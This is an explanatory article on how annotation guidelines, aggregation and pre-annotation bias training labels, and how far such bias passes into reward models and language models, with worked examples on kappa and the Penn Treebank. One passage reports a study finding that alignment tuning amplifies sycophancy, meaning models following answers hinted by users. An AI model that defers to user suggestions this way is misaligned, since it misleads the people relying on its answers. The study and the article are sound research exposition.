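# How biases in annotation schemes carry over into the specifications of language models

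## Annotation schemes, labels and specifications

Annotation means labeling text, images or recordings to train or test computer programs. An annotator might label each word of a newspaper article with its part of speech, mark a comment as abusive or harmless, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators usually follow an annotation scheme, which consists of the available labels, the written guidelines, the labeling interface and the procedure for deciding who labels what.

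For several decades, statistical programs for processing language depended on labelled data, and they learned the flaws in the annotation schemes along with everything else. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from unlabelled text. Late in training, however, their developers also use human judgements to settle how the models should behave, and those judgements come from annotation schemes too. The evidence that the schemes are biased is often much better than the evidence of how far those biases carry over into the models' behaviour.

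### From guideline to trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. Response A is a single sentence that gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a hard one. Response B gives the same times in a numbered list of eight steps, with advice on choosing a pan. To find out which response is better, the developer hires three annotators, who label the pair independently. They can choose "A is better" or "B is better", but the interface has no option for a tie. The annotation guidelines, the written rules and examples that tell annotators which label to give, include the sentence "choose the response that answers more completely".

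Two of them choose B. The other chooses A, because the user asked only for a time. The developer now has to combine the three labels into one, a step known as aggregation. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes the usual options: keep only the most common label, have the annotators discuss each disagreement, or let a tie-breaker decide. Under a majority vote, the dataset records the egg pair as "B is better" and omits the vote for A. That label becomes part of the gold standard, the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Most major public preference datasets also give one label per item, which comes from either a single annotator or a consensus, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025).

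Any part of the scheme could have changed the result. One annotator might have voted differently if the guidelines had read "choose the response that fits the question", and another might have done so if there had been a tie button. Some projects use pre-annotation, in which annotators correct a machine's label instead of labeling from scratch. Others use an AI annotator, a language model that labels data in place of a person.

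*Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) points out that the annotation scheme itself defines what a correct label is, so researchers have no outside answer key for the egg pair or any other item. Instead, they check whether independent annotators who follow the same guidelines assign the same labels. The standard procedure is to write guidelines, test them on a sample, revise them where annotators disagree, and test again until agreement is high enough. Full-scale labelling can then begin, with as few as one annotator per item.

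### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label. The simplest measure, raw agreement, is the share of items on which two annotators match. Some matches happen by chance, and the number depends on how common each label is. Artstein gives the example of a text of more than 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to the category of interest. Two annotators who each marked 200 words or symbols, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text.

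Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels to items at random while keeping their own label proportions. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level.

Suppose two annotators answer yes or no to the question "Is B better?" for 100 pairs of responses like the egg pair. The table gives two possible outcomes. In both, each annotator is the one who answered yes in half of the disagreements.

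| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 85 |
| Both say no | 40 | 5 |
| They differ | 20 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In the balanced set, each annotator says yes to 50 pairs. By chance they would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both say no to another 0.25, so p_e is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the lopsided set, each says yes to 90 pairs, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

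The order reverses because yes is so common in the lopsided set. Two people who said yes at random nine times in ten, without reading the responses, would agree on 82 pairs out of 100. The actual annotators agree on 8 more pairs than that, out of a possible 18. In the balanced set, they agree on 30 more than chance, out of a possible 50. Agreement is also higher in the balanced set if we count only the pairs to which at least one annotator said no. The annotators agree on 40 of the 60 such pairs in the balanced set, and on 5 of the 15 in the lopsided set.

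*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports a more extreme case from real data, a tag that both annotators used very rarely, with raw agreement of 98.99% and a kappa of nearly zero. Statisticians dispute whether such results are a fault in the measure, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out the two positions. Gwet objects that the formula for chance agreement wrongly treats every label as if annotators had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that reliability is hard to achieve in any population whose members are nearly all alike. The second view seems more useful for training data. If a model is supposed to learn the rare label, a kappa near zero is a fair warning, although it is best read beside the raw agreement and the label counts.

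Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. For larger groups and for graded labels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which has much the same scale, and computational linguists have tended to accept values above 0.8 as reliable. A single overall value can hide disagreement on part of the data. Artstein recounts a study in which four annotators rated the coherence of an automated question-answering character's replies. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 on the character's direct answers, but 0.097 on its evasive, off-topic replies, which made up about half of the data. The annotators could distinguish direct answers from evasive replies but could not consistently rank the evasive replies by coherence.

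### Error, variation and scheme bias

An annotation error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as a misread rule or a slip like clicking on B when meaning to choose A. Human label variation is disagreement in which more than one label is defensible. For example, one annotator may prefer A because the user wanted a quick answer, while another prefers B because beginners need the steps. Scheme bias is a regular pattern in the labels caused by the annotation scheme rather than the thing being labelled. For instance, the phrase "more completely" in a scheme may repeatedly lead annotators who make no errors to choose the longer response, even when most users would be happier with the shorter one.

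Counting votes is not enough to tell error from legitimate variation in labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open, and write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged every label and reason, including their own, without seeing whose they were. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason. In one pair, the first sentence said that newspapers might charge only five or six cents for each preprint, and the second that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had answered "true", which all four later rejected. Another had answered "false" and took it back, though two colleagues found the reason sound. Both labels were errors by the study's rule,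 but the second is less clearly a mistake, since the annotator may have changed their mind after reading the other reasons.

Of 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 failed the test. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and still left an average of 1.5 labels per item. The researchers had drawn the items from a collection chosen for disagreement, so the proportions do not describe annotation in general. Even so, removing mistakes can leave an item with more than one label. Preference data has revived the debate over whether developers should treat the remaining disagreement as noise or keep it as information.

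Scheme bias needs a different test because it appears only when the scheme changes and the items stay the same. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, with 354 participants and 300 news articles. Each participant used a randomly assigned definition to rate six articles for several kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. Average ratings were 3.77 when "linguistic bias" was defined as slanted word choice, 3.40 when it was defined as grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it was defined as demeaning labels. The participants' political orientation and attitudes to gender changed the ratings by less than a tenth of a point.

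These shifts are real but modest. The choice of definition accounted for about 4% of the variance in ratings of linguistic bias and about 1% or less in the other three categories. Agreement among people given the same definition was also low (an alpha of 0.39 overall), so a definition shifted the average rating but did not determine the label of any one article. The three definitions describe different things, and the participants did what they were told. This makes scheme bias hard to spot from inside a dataset, because the column of labels would be headed "linguistic bias" in each case. When Wessel and colleagues gave the same task to four language models, the gap between definitions was wider for the model than for the human participants in 15 of 16 comparisons.

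Annotators can agree perfectly and still share a bias, because kappa and similar coefficients only compare annotators with one another, and all of them have read the same guidelines. If every annotator applies "more completely" by choosing the longer response, and the longer response is A half the time and B half the time, raw agreement and kappa are both 1. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare the situation to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of a UCLA team that worked hard to get coders to agree on categories of television violence. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The usual practice of repeatedly testing and revising guidelines carries this risk because it favors rules that people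 can apply consistently, and a crude rule is often easier to apply consistently than a good one.

When annotators write the data themselves, the scheme can leave an annotation artifact, a surface pattern that comes from how the data were collected and lets a model guess the label. The examples in the guidelines are one source of these patterns. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets, mostly of questions written by crowdworkers, and found that on average 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one dominant wording. About 60% of the questions the workers then wrote shared it too.

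### Labelled corpora, preference data and reward models

To build a program that chose between responses A and B by the older methods, engineers would have designed features by hand, such as the number of words, whether the text contains a numbered list, and how many words of the question recur in the answer. (Part-of-speech taggers generated such features in bulk from templates.) Annotators would have supplied a labelled corpus, and training would have given each feature a numerical weight so that the weighted sum reproduced the gold labels as often as possible. The program would have no information about good answers beyond its features and labels. If the guidelines steered annotators toward B, and B contained a numbered list, training would raise the weight on numbered lists, and nothing else in the program could lower it.

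In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text that they have gathered rather than commissioned. The resulting base model can already produce both a terse answer about eggs and an eight-step list. Developers then adjust it, typically by training it first on example answers and then on preference data, which consists of human or AI judgements of which of several responses is best, or how good each one is. The egg pair with its label "B is better" is one item of preference data.

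Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between the numbers and the judgements is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to estimate the strength of sports teams from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If B's reward is 1.1 points higher than A's, the formula gives B a 75% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding ten points to every reward would not change the probabilities.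 The formula also has no term for why B won, because completeness, length and the numbered list are all combined into a single reward.

A reward model can score millions of responses that no annotator will read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers can also use the scores to pick the best of several responses or to filter training data. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

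The penalty matters for any claim about where a bias comes from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the model that this training approximates:

π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z_x

The new probability of a response y to a prompt x is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The constant β sets how strongly reward counts, and Z_x makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the short answer about eggs (A) 80% of the time and the long one (B) 20%, B's reward is 1.1 points higher, and β is 1. The factor for B is then about three times the factor for A, and B's share rises from 20% to about 43%. The trained model still gives A more often, even though the labels favoured B, because its behaviour depends on pretraining as well as on the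 labels.

### Three senses of "specification"

A specification is whatever defines good behaviour for training. Writers on language models use the word for the labels together with their guidelines, for the reward model, and for a written document of rules or principles that people or AI annotators apply. These three can conflict. The document may call for short answers to simple questions, while labels collected by asking which answer responds "more completely" favour the longer one. A reward model trained on those labels may also have picked up a preference for numbered lists that nobody wrote down or chose. Anyone who claims that a bias has entered "the specification" therefore has to say which of the three they mean.

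### Four links in a claim of transfer

To show that a bias in an annotation scheme has carried over into a language model, one has to establish four things:

1. The scheme shapes the labels.
2. The labels train a language model, or select among its versions or responses.
3. The model shows the bias.
4. Other causes, such as pretraining, are excluded.

Wessel and colleagues randomly assigned definitions to raters, so their experiment supports the link from scheme to labels about as directly as an experiment can. It doesn't show whether the bias carries over to a model, because nobody trained one on the ratings. To trace that step, outsiders need to know which labels a developer used and how annotators produced them, and this information has become scarce. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators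 were and how those annotators were trained. Outsiders also need to test the model on new prompts to see whether it is biased in the direction expected from the labels.

The hardest part is excluding other causes, because a pretrained model has already learned human habits from a great deal of text before it is trained on any preference labels. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on two families of base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama favored variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference was already present in the base models, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Someone who looked only at the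 Llama version might have wrongly attributed its preference for "Freedom" to the annotators.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction data. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, repeated every combination with three random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The study used instructions with example answers, not preference labels, so it does not establish what preference training does. The base models had also shown little bias before instruction training. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort logical judgement, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original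 tuning and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining creates a latent bias, which later training brings out.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) attributes more of the bias to later training. It studies tendencies to follow a hint in the prompt, such as an answer that the user suggests. Base models almost never followed the hints. The internal pattern behind the behaviour was faintly present in them, and tuning amplified it three- to fivefold. The paper also notes that pretraining may not be a clean baseline, because the developers of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, used earlier, already tuned models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Annotators' preferences can pass to the next generation of models this way, and a comparison of base and tuned versions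 would then attribute them to pretraining.

A direct test would keep the base model fixed and vary the annotation scheme. Two groups of annotators would label the same pairs of responses, one choosing the response that answers "more completely" and the other choosing the response that "fits the question". The researchers would train one model on each set of labels, and repeat this with several random seeds and on more than one base model. If the trained models differed in the same direction as the labels, and by more than the variation between seeds, pretraining could not explain the difference.

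## Part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank

Researchers have run something close to that test on part-of-speech taggers, an older and simpler kind of program that labels each word of a text as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. For many years most English taggers learned from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts that the University of Pennsylvania annotated between 1989 and 1996. These taggers had little or no pretraining, so the labels account for nearly everything they do.

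### The tags, the manual and the tagger's first draft

*The Penn Treebank*, by Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, lists 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. NN marks a singular noun, JJ an adjective, VBD a past-tense verb and VBN a past participle. The designers started from the Brown Corpus, an earlier annotated collection with 87 basic tags, and dropped a distinction wherever users could recover it from the word itself or from the structure of the sentence. For example, the tag IN covers both the preposition in "after lunch" and the conjunction in "after we ate". The designers also preferred to tag a word by its role in the sentence, so "one" in "the one" is tagged as a noun rather than a number.

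Beatrice Santorini's 1990 tagging manual settles many borderline cases by rule. For example, hyphenated modifiers before a noun are adjectives, and "worth" is a preposition in "worth ten dollars". Annotators who could not decide could give a word two tags, but they rarely did. Manning, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), counted 147 such words among the more than one million in the Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* articles.

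An automatic tagger first labelled every word, and annotators then corrected its output, an early case of pre-annotation. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) gives a sample that begins "Battle-tested industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers". The tagger had labelled "Battle-tested" a proper noun, "buck" an infinitive and "up" a preposition. The annotator changed them to an adjective, a present-tense verb and a particle. Early in the project, 7–9% of the tagger's labels were wrong, about half of them because its tag set drew different distinctions from the Treebank's. Later taggers reduced the error rate to 2–6%.

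Annotators changed a tag by moving the cursor to the word and typing a new tag, and accepted a tag by doing nothing. After a month's practice, they got through more than 3,000 words an hour. The published version contains only the final tags, so users cannot tell whether an annotator considered and accepted a tag or overlooked it.

### How a feature-based tagger works

A typical tagger of the period looks at each word in its context c and gives every possible tag t a probability:

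P(t | c) = exp(Σ_i w_i f_i(t, c)) / Σ_t′ exp(Σ_i w_i f_i(t′, c))

Each feature f_i equals 1 when a particular tag occurs in a particular context, and 0 otherwise. For example, one feature might equal 1 when the tag is NN and the previous word is "the". Training gives each feature a weight w_i. The sum in the denominator runs over all the tags so that the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this a log-linear model because the logarithm of the probability is a weighted sum of the features, minus a term that is the same for every tag.

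In the phrase "a 60% slash in the common stock dividend", from Manning's paper, "slash" is a noun, but it appeared several times in the training data, always as a verb. Suppose (the weights are invented) that the feature pairing "slash" with the verb tag has a weight of 3.5, and the features pairing the noun tag with the surrounding words add up to 2.0. If no other tag or feature counts, the probability of a verb is e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + e^2.0), or about 82%, so the tagger wrongly tags the word as a verb. With two candidates, this formula is the logistic function of the difference in their scores, which the Bradley–Terry model also uses to turn rewards into preferences.

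The program used templates such as "this word's tag with the previous word" and created a feature for each combination that was frequent enough in the training data. The simplest tagger in Manning's comparison has templates that pair the current word's tag with the previous word, the word itself, the next word, the previous tag, and the two previous tags together, along with some features for unknown words. Every template includes the current word's tag, so every feature presupposes the tag set. However its features are designed, the tagger cannot learn to separate prepositions from the conjunctions that share the tag IN with them.

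Manning then added features and measured the results on about 130,000 words and punctuation marks that the tagger had not seen in training.

| Features included | Number of features | Words tagged correctly | Sentences without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic templates | 248,798 | 96.92% | 52.07% |
| Also the tags that follow | 460,551 | 97.18% | 55.62% |
| Also words two places away, and more rare features | 730,178 | 97.20% | 56.23% |
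| Also word shapes, such as capital letters and digits | 731,661 | 97.25% | 56.52% |
| Also classes of words used in similar contexts | 737,955 | 97.28% | 56.79% |

Nearly tripling the number of features removed about 12% of the errors. The word classes in the last row came from some 300 million words of unlabelled text, so this version of the tagger had something like a small amount of pretraining. The classes helped mainly with words missing from the training data.

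### Seven kinds of error

Manning sorted 100 of the tagger's remaining errors into seven classes. When he was unsure, he gave half a point to each of two classes.

| Class | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word never seen with this tag | 4.5% | "slash" as a noun |
| Word never seen at all | 4.5% | "substandard construction", where the tagger output a noun |
| Tagger could plausibly have got it right | 16% | "overnight" as an adverb in "market players overnight in Tokyo" |
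| Needs wider understanding of the text | 19.5% | "They set up absurd situations", which may be present or past |
| Right tag unclear even in context | 12% | "discontinued operations", with an adjective or a participle |
| Gold standard inconsistent, or no rule | 28% | "the '30s", as a number or as a plural noun |
| Gold standard wrong | 15.5% | "hit" as a base-form verb in "Our market got hit" |

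In the last two classes, which make up 43.5% of the sample, the problem was in the labels. The tagging manual had no rule for expressions like "the '30s", and the annotators had used the two tags almost equally often, so a tagger can do no better than chance on such words. By contrast, the tag on "hit" is an annotation error. More unlabelled text or better machine learning would have helped mostly with the first three classes, which make up a quarter of the sample.

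These are one person's judgements of 100 cases, so the 28% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. A separate count by Blaheta, in *Handling noisy training and testing data*, supports this finding. He examined the errors of a program that learned the Treebank's function tags, which mark a phrase as a subject, a time, a place and so on. He attributed 18% of the reported errors to mistakes in the Treebank and another 13% to systematic inconsistency.

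Neither count fully measures scheme bias. If every annotator follows the same convention, the tagger learns it and is scored as correct, because the test labels follow it too. Tagging "one" as a noun therefore never appears in an error analysis, even if a linguist might object to it. Only conventions that the annotators applied unevenly affect the score.

The Penn Treebank tags "worth" inconsistently. The tagging manual makes it a preposition before a measure phrase, but the later manual for sentence structure mostly treats it as the head of an adjective phrase. A comment in the later manual's source file reads, "Sorry, there ain't no 'right' way for these." Of 114 instances in the *Wall Street Journal* articles, annotators tagged 65 as adjectives, 39 as nouns and 10 as prepositions. Most of the noun tags are correct, as in "net worth". Manning argues that in the remaining instances the word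 has some properties of an adjective and some of a preposition, and that any single tag is a convention adopted for convenience.

### Retraining on corrected labels

Manning then corrected some of the tags. He wrote a couple of hundred rules that found suspect tags using the Treebank's sentence diagrams, which annotators had drawn more carefully than they had checked the tags. One rule, for words such as "that" and "because" where they introduce a clause, matched 285 times. Some rules fixed outright mistakes, while others made the tags consistent where annotators had disagreed, often by adopting the majority's choice. For example, he tagged "States" in "United States" as a plural proper noun because annotators had used the plural tag in such names about three-quarters of the time.

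He then trained the same kind of tagger on the original and the corrected labels, and tested each version on both.

| | Tested on original labels | Tested on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original labels | 97.28% | 97.38% |
| Trained on corrected labels | 97.21% | 97.75% |

The two taggers share a design and were trained on the same sentences, but with different labels, a comparison that is hard to find for language models. Each tagger beat the other on the labels that matched its training. The gap is only about 90 words on the original labels, which would mean little by itself, but nearly 500 on the corrected labels. Correcting only the training data made the score worse. Manning suggests that the tagger trained on the original labels had learned some of the pattern in the "inconsistent" tags, and that the pattern continued in the test data.

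Correcting both the training and test data raised accuracy by 0.47 points, more than all the added features had. On the final test data the gain was 0.35 points, and the share of sentences without an error rose from 56.92% to 61.81%. Part of the gain came from the corrected test being easier, because it had fewer arbitrary answers. Blaheta would have corrected only the test data, because most users of a program have to train it on noisy labels. In Manning's figures, that raises accuracy by 0.10 points but doesn't remove the errors learned in training.

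### Repeated strings with different tags

Inconsistent labels are easier to find than consistently bad ones because the dataset itself contains the evidence. Dickinson and Meurers, in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, searched the Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* articles for strings of words that occur more than once with different tags. Their program first lists every word with more than one tag. It then extends each one by a word to the left or right, keeps the longer string if it still occurs at least twice with different tags, and repeats until no such strings remain. One 224-word passage appears twice, with different tags on ten of its words.

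Some variation in a word's tags is legitimate, since "can" may be a verb or a noun. Variation is less likely to be legitimate when the word appears in a longer identical context. A 25-word sentence about the *Journal*'s centennial year appears 14 times, with "centennial" tagged as an adjective in four of them and as a noun in ten. Dickinson and Meurers checked 2,495 variations in strings of six words or more by hand and judged 2,436 to be errors. Most of the 59 exceptions were at the edge of the string, where the next word outside it could change the grammar. The two researchers corrected 4,417 tags as a result.

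In 140 of the erroneous variations, Dickinson and Meurers could see that the tags ought to match but could not work out from the manual which tag was right. "Brothers" in "Salomon Brothers" is tagged as a singular proper noun 42 times and a plural one 30 times, and "Motors" in "General Motors" is tagged as singular 35 times and plural 51 times. Annotators did not always follow the manual's rules either. They tagged hyphenated modifiers as adjectives, as the manual requires, 8,605 times, but Dickinson and Meurers found another 2,466 hyphenated words in front of nouns with noun tags, most of them violations. In "stock-index futures", the first word is tagged as an adjective 41 times and a noun 36 times.

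Differences between annotators explain part of this. Manning cites Adwait Ratnaparkhi's finding that for common words such as "about", the annotator's name was one of the best predictors of the tag. Blaheta found the same pattern with "ago", which follows its noun phrase, while English prepositions normally come before theirs. Annotators sometimes tagged it as a preposition in six sections of the Treebank and always as an adverb in the others. A tagger trained on all the sections learns a mixture of these habits.

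### Whether definitions or annotators set the limit

Clearer rules would help only if annotators could apply them. In *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance*, Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson (2006) tried to find out whether consistent tagging is limited first by the precision of the rules or by annotators' ability to apply them. They used SUSANNE, a scheme with 333 tags and exceptionally detailed rules. Sampson, whose 1995 book sets out the scheme, and Babarczy, who also knew it in detail, independently tagged about 6,000 words of informal English and agreed on 97.4% of items.

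Of the 183 disagreements between annotators, 53 were slips or misjudgements where the rules gave a clear answer. In one, an annotator tagged "worth" as an adjective, although the SUSANNE scheme treats it as a preposition. Only 15 came from vague or contradictory rules, and ten of those came from a single contradiction about acronyms. Babarczy and colleagues conclude that annotation is limited more by people's ability to follow a scheme than by the precision of its definitions.

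That conclusion depends on which disagreements one blames on the scheme. Another 29 concerned words such as "training", which annotators were supposed to settle by consulting a dictionary, but their dictionary had no definitions or examples. Six more arose where the scheme needed a routine extension. Together with the 15, these make 50, or 27% of the total. A further 59 arose because an annotator lacked some necessary fact. For example, the scheme tags a proper name according to its original bearer, so tagging "Medau" correctly in "Medau Society" requires knowing that the society's exercises are named after a man called Medau. A rule that experts cannot apply without research does not seem precise. If these cases are included, the scheme accounts for 60% of the disagreements.

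Precise rules can produce agreement. Manning points to a rival tradition, English Constraint Grammar, whose annotators agreed on up to 99.3% of tags before discussing their differences. This was partly due to simplifying rules, such as tagging every "-ing" participle in front of a noun as an adjective, regardless of its meaning. Manning notes that a scheme that gave each word the same tag in every context would be perfectly consistent.

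### Why correcting a tagger raises agreement

The Penn team chose pre-annotation based on an experiment at the start of the project. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand and corrected the tagger's output on four others. Marcus reports that tagging took an average of 44 minutes per 1,000 words and correcting took 20. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 7.2% of words when they tagged by hand and on 4.1% when they corrected the tagger. The second figure drops to 3.5% if one text is excluded, which was full of a symbol standing in for chemical formulas that the guidelines didn't cover.

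The lower rate of disagreement does not necessarily mean that the labels were better, because two annotators correcting the same tagger output can miss the same errors. If neither changed anything, they would agree on every word and keep every error the tagger made. Manning presumes that some of the agreement came from annotators adopting the tagger's conventions. He also suspects that the many past participles tagged as past tense are tagger errors that nobody caught.

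Because consistent labels can still be wrong, Marcus and his co-authors also compared the labels with a benchmark. Annotators differed from the benchmark on 5.4% of words when tagging from scratch and 4.0% when correcting the automatic tagger's output, which favours pre-annotation. But the team had made the benchmark by converting the Brown Corpus's own tags and correcting them by hand, and the tagger had been trained on the same corpus. The benchmark may therefore have been biased toward the tagger's output. The annotators had also trained for fifteen hours on correcting and only six on tagging, and all of them did the tagging first.

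Babarczy and colleagues found less cause for concern. In their last experiment, one annotator corrected an automatic tagger's output while the other chose tags from a dictionary's list, and they swapped roles for a second text. Ignoring the finest distinctions, the annotators agreed on 96.3% and 95.4% of items, against 98.0% when both had used the dictionary. Almost half of the 300 disagreements, however, came from systematic differences between the tagger's dictionary and the SUSANNE scheme. For instance, the tagger could label "disturbing" an adjective, but SUSANNE requires it to be tagged as a participle. Without those cases, agreement rose to 98.1% and 97.3%, and Babarczy and colleagues infer that experts can resist a tagger's mistakes. The excluded cases matter most for the question of transfer, because they show that two of the people who knew the scheme best accepted the tagger's conventions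 even though they noticed its random errors.

### Three gold standards for the same sentences

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, directly measured anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a value they have already been shown. Five trained students at MIT annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. They labelled each word's part of speech, its head (the word it depends on, as "red" depends on "apples" in "red apples") and its relation to that head, such as subject or object.

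For each sentence, they assigned the students to roles at random. One student labelled the sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result, which gave a human-based gold standard. A third reviewed the output of Turbo, a program that tags words and then parses the sentence. A fourth reviewed the output of the Stanford tagger combined with the RBG parser. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels. They had to delete a special sign to approve a word's labels, so they could not approve labels by skipping over them.

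The table shows both programs' scores against each gold standard. The last figure in each cell is the share of words with the right head and relation.

| Gold standard based on | Turbo: tags / heads / heads with relations | Stanford and RBG: tags / heads / heads with relations |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 95.32 / 87.29 / 82.29 | 95.59 / 87.19 / 82.05 |
| Turbo's output | 97.62 / 91.86 / 89.16 | 96.64 / 89.16 / 84.86 |
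| Stanford and RBG's output | 96.43 / 88.65 / 84.42 | 97.76 / 91.22 / 87.87 |

The two programs are about equally accurate when scored against the human labels. Each clearly outperforms the other on the gold standard that reviewers made from its own output, with about half as many measured errors as on the human labels. Which program looks better therefore depends on whose output the reviewers started from. Each program also scores higher on the other's gold standard than on the human one, presumably because the two share some tagging choices that reviewers left unchanged.

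A higher score would be welcome if the reviewed labels were better. To check whether they were, the fifth student ranked the gold standards wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. The human-based label ranked above the Turbo-based one in 64% of disagreements over tags, 64% over heads and 62% over relations. It ranked above the labels based on Stanford and RBG in 57%, 61% and 58%, though the result for tags could be due to chance. The comparison is a little unfair because two people had worked on each human-based label and only one on each of the others. That could explain some of the difference in quality, but not why each program does best on its own gold standard.

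Most of the harm came from labels that only one program had proposed. When a reviewer had approved such a label, judges preferred the human alternative 74–85% of the time. When both programs had proposed the label, judges preferred the human one only 52% of the time for tags and relations, which is close to chance, and 58% of the time for heads, a small but statistically significant difference. Berzak and colleagues suggest that annotators could review the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. This is a sensible way to save time, but both programs were trained on the same treebank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

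The study also measured how often two annotators agreed when they tagged 300 *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Treebank without a machine. They matched on 94.78% of tags, and on 95.65% after separate reviewers had corrected each version. Taggers had been scoring more than 97% against the Treebank's labels for over a decade. They had learned patterns specific to those labels, since it is hard to believe that they analyzed English grammar better than trained linguistics students. Some of these patterns are in no manual, and some may have come from the tagger that drafted the labels.

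### From treebanks to language models

It is not obvious how the tags themselves could affect a chatbot. A language model learns to predict words, and whether annotators called "worth" an adjective or a preposition makes no difference to that task. Even in 2011, Manning doubted that the choice would affect many applications.

The practice of having people approve a machine's output is a more likely route. Annotators who edit a language model's draft answer, or check an AI annotator's labels, are in much the same position as the Penn annotators. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant checked ten emission figures presented as an AI system's extractions from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves, which let them control the errors. They varied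 whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants who flagged an error had to supply the correct figure, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

Participants who had to supply a correction made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The Penn interface likewise required effort only to change a tag. The bonus had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI, which the researchers had surveyed a week earlier, best predicted their performance. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. The finding about attitudes is a correlation, since attitudes cannot be assigned at random.

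All the participants saw suggestions, so the experiment shows what makes people more or less willing to accept them but doesn't measure how far the suggestions moved their judgement. Participants could also check the suggestions against the page, which contained the right answer. An annotator who edits a chatbot's advice usually can't do this and might be easier to sway, but that is a guess. Neither Beck et al. nor Berzak et al. trained a model on the labels they collected.

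There is still reason to expect training to pass the effect on. Beck and colleagues cite Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot's finding that errors after pre-annotation are more regular than those people make unaided. Scattered errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but a model can learn regular ones, as Manning's taggers did. If that model then pre-annotates the next round, reviewers will start from the mistakes that earlier reviewers let through.

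## Crowd-written inference and reading-comprehension data

The Penn annotators labelled sentences that journalists had already written. By the mid-2010s neural networks needed hundreds of thousands of training examples, and researchers began paying crowdworkers, people who do small tasks through a website, to write the sentences as well as label them. Such an annotation scheme can bias the text itself, even when every label is correct.

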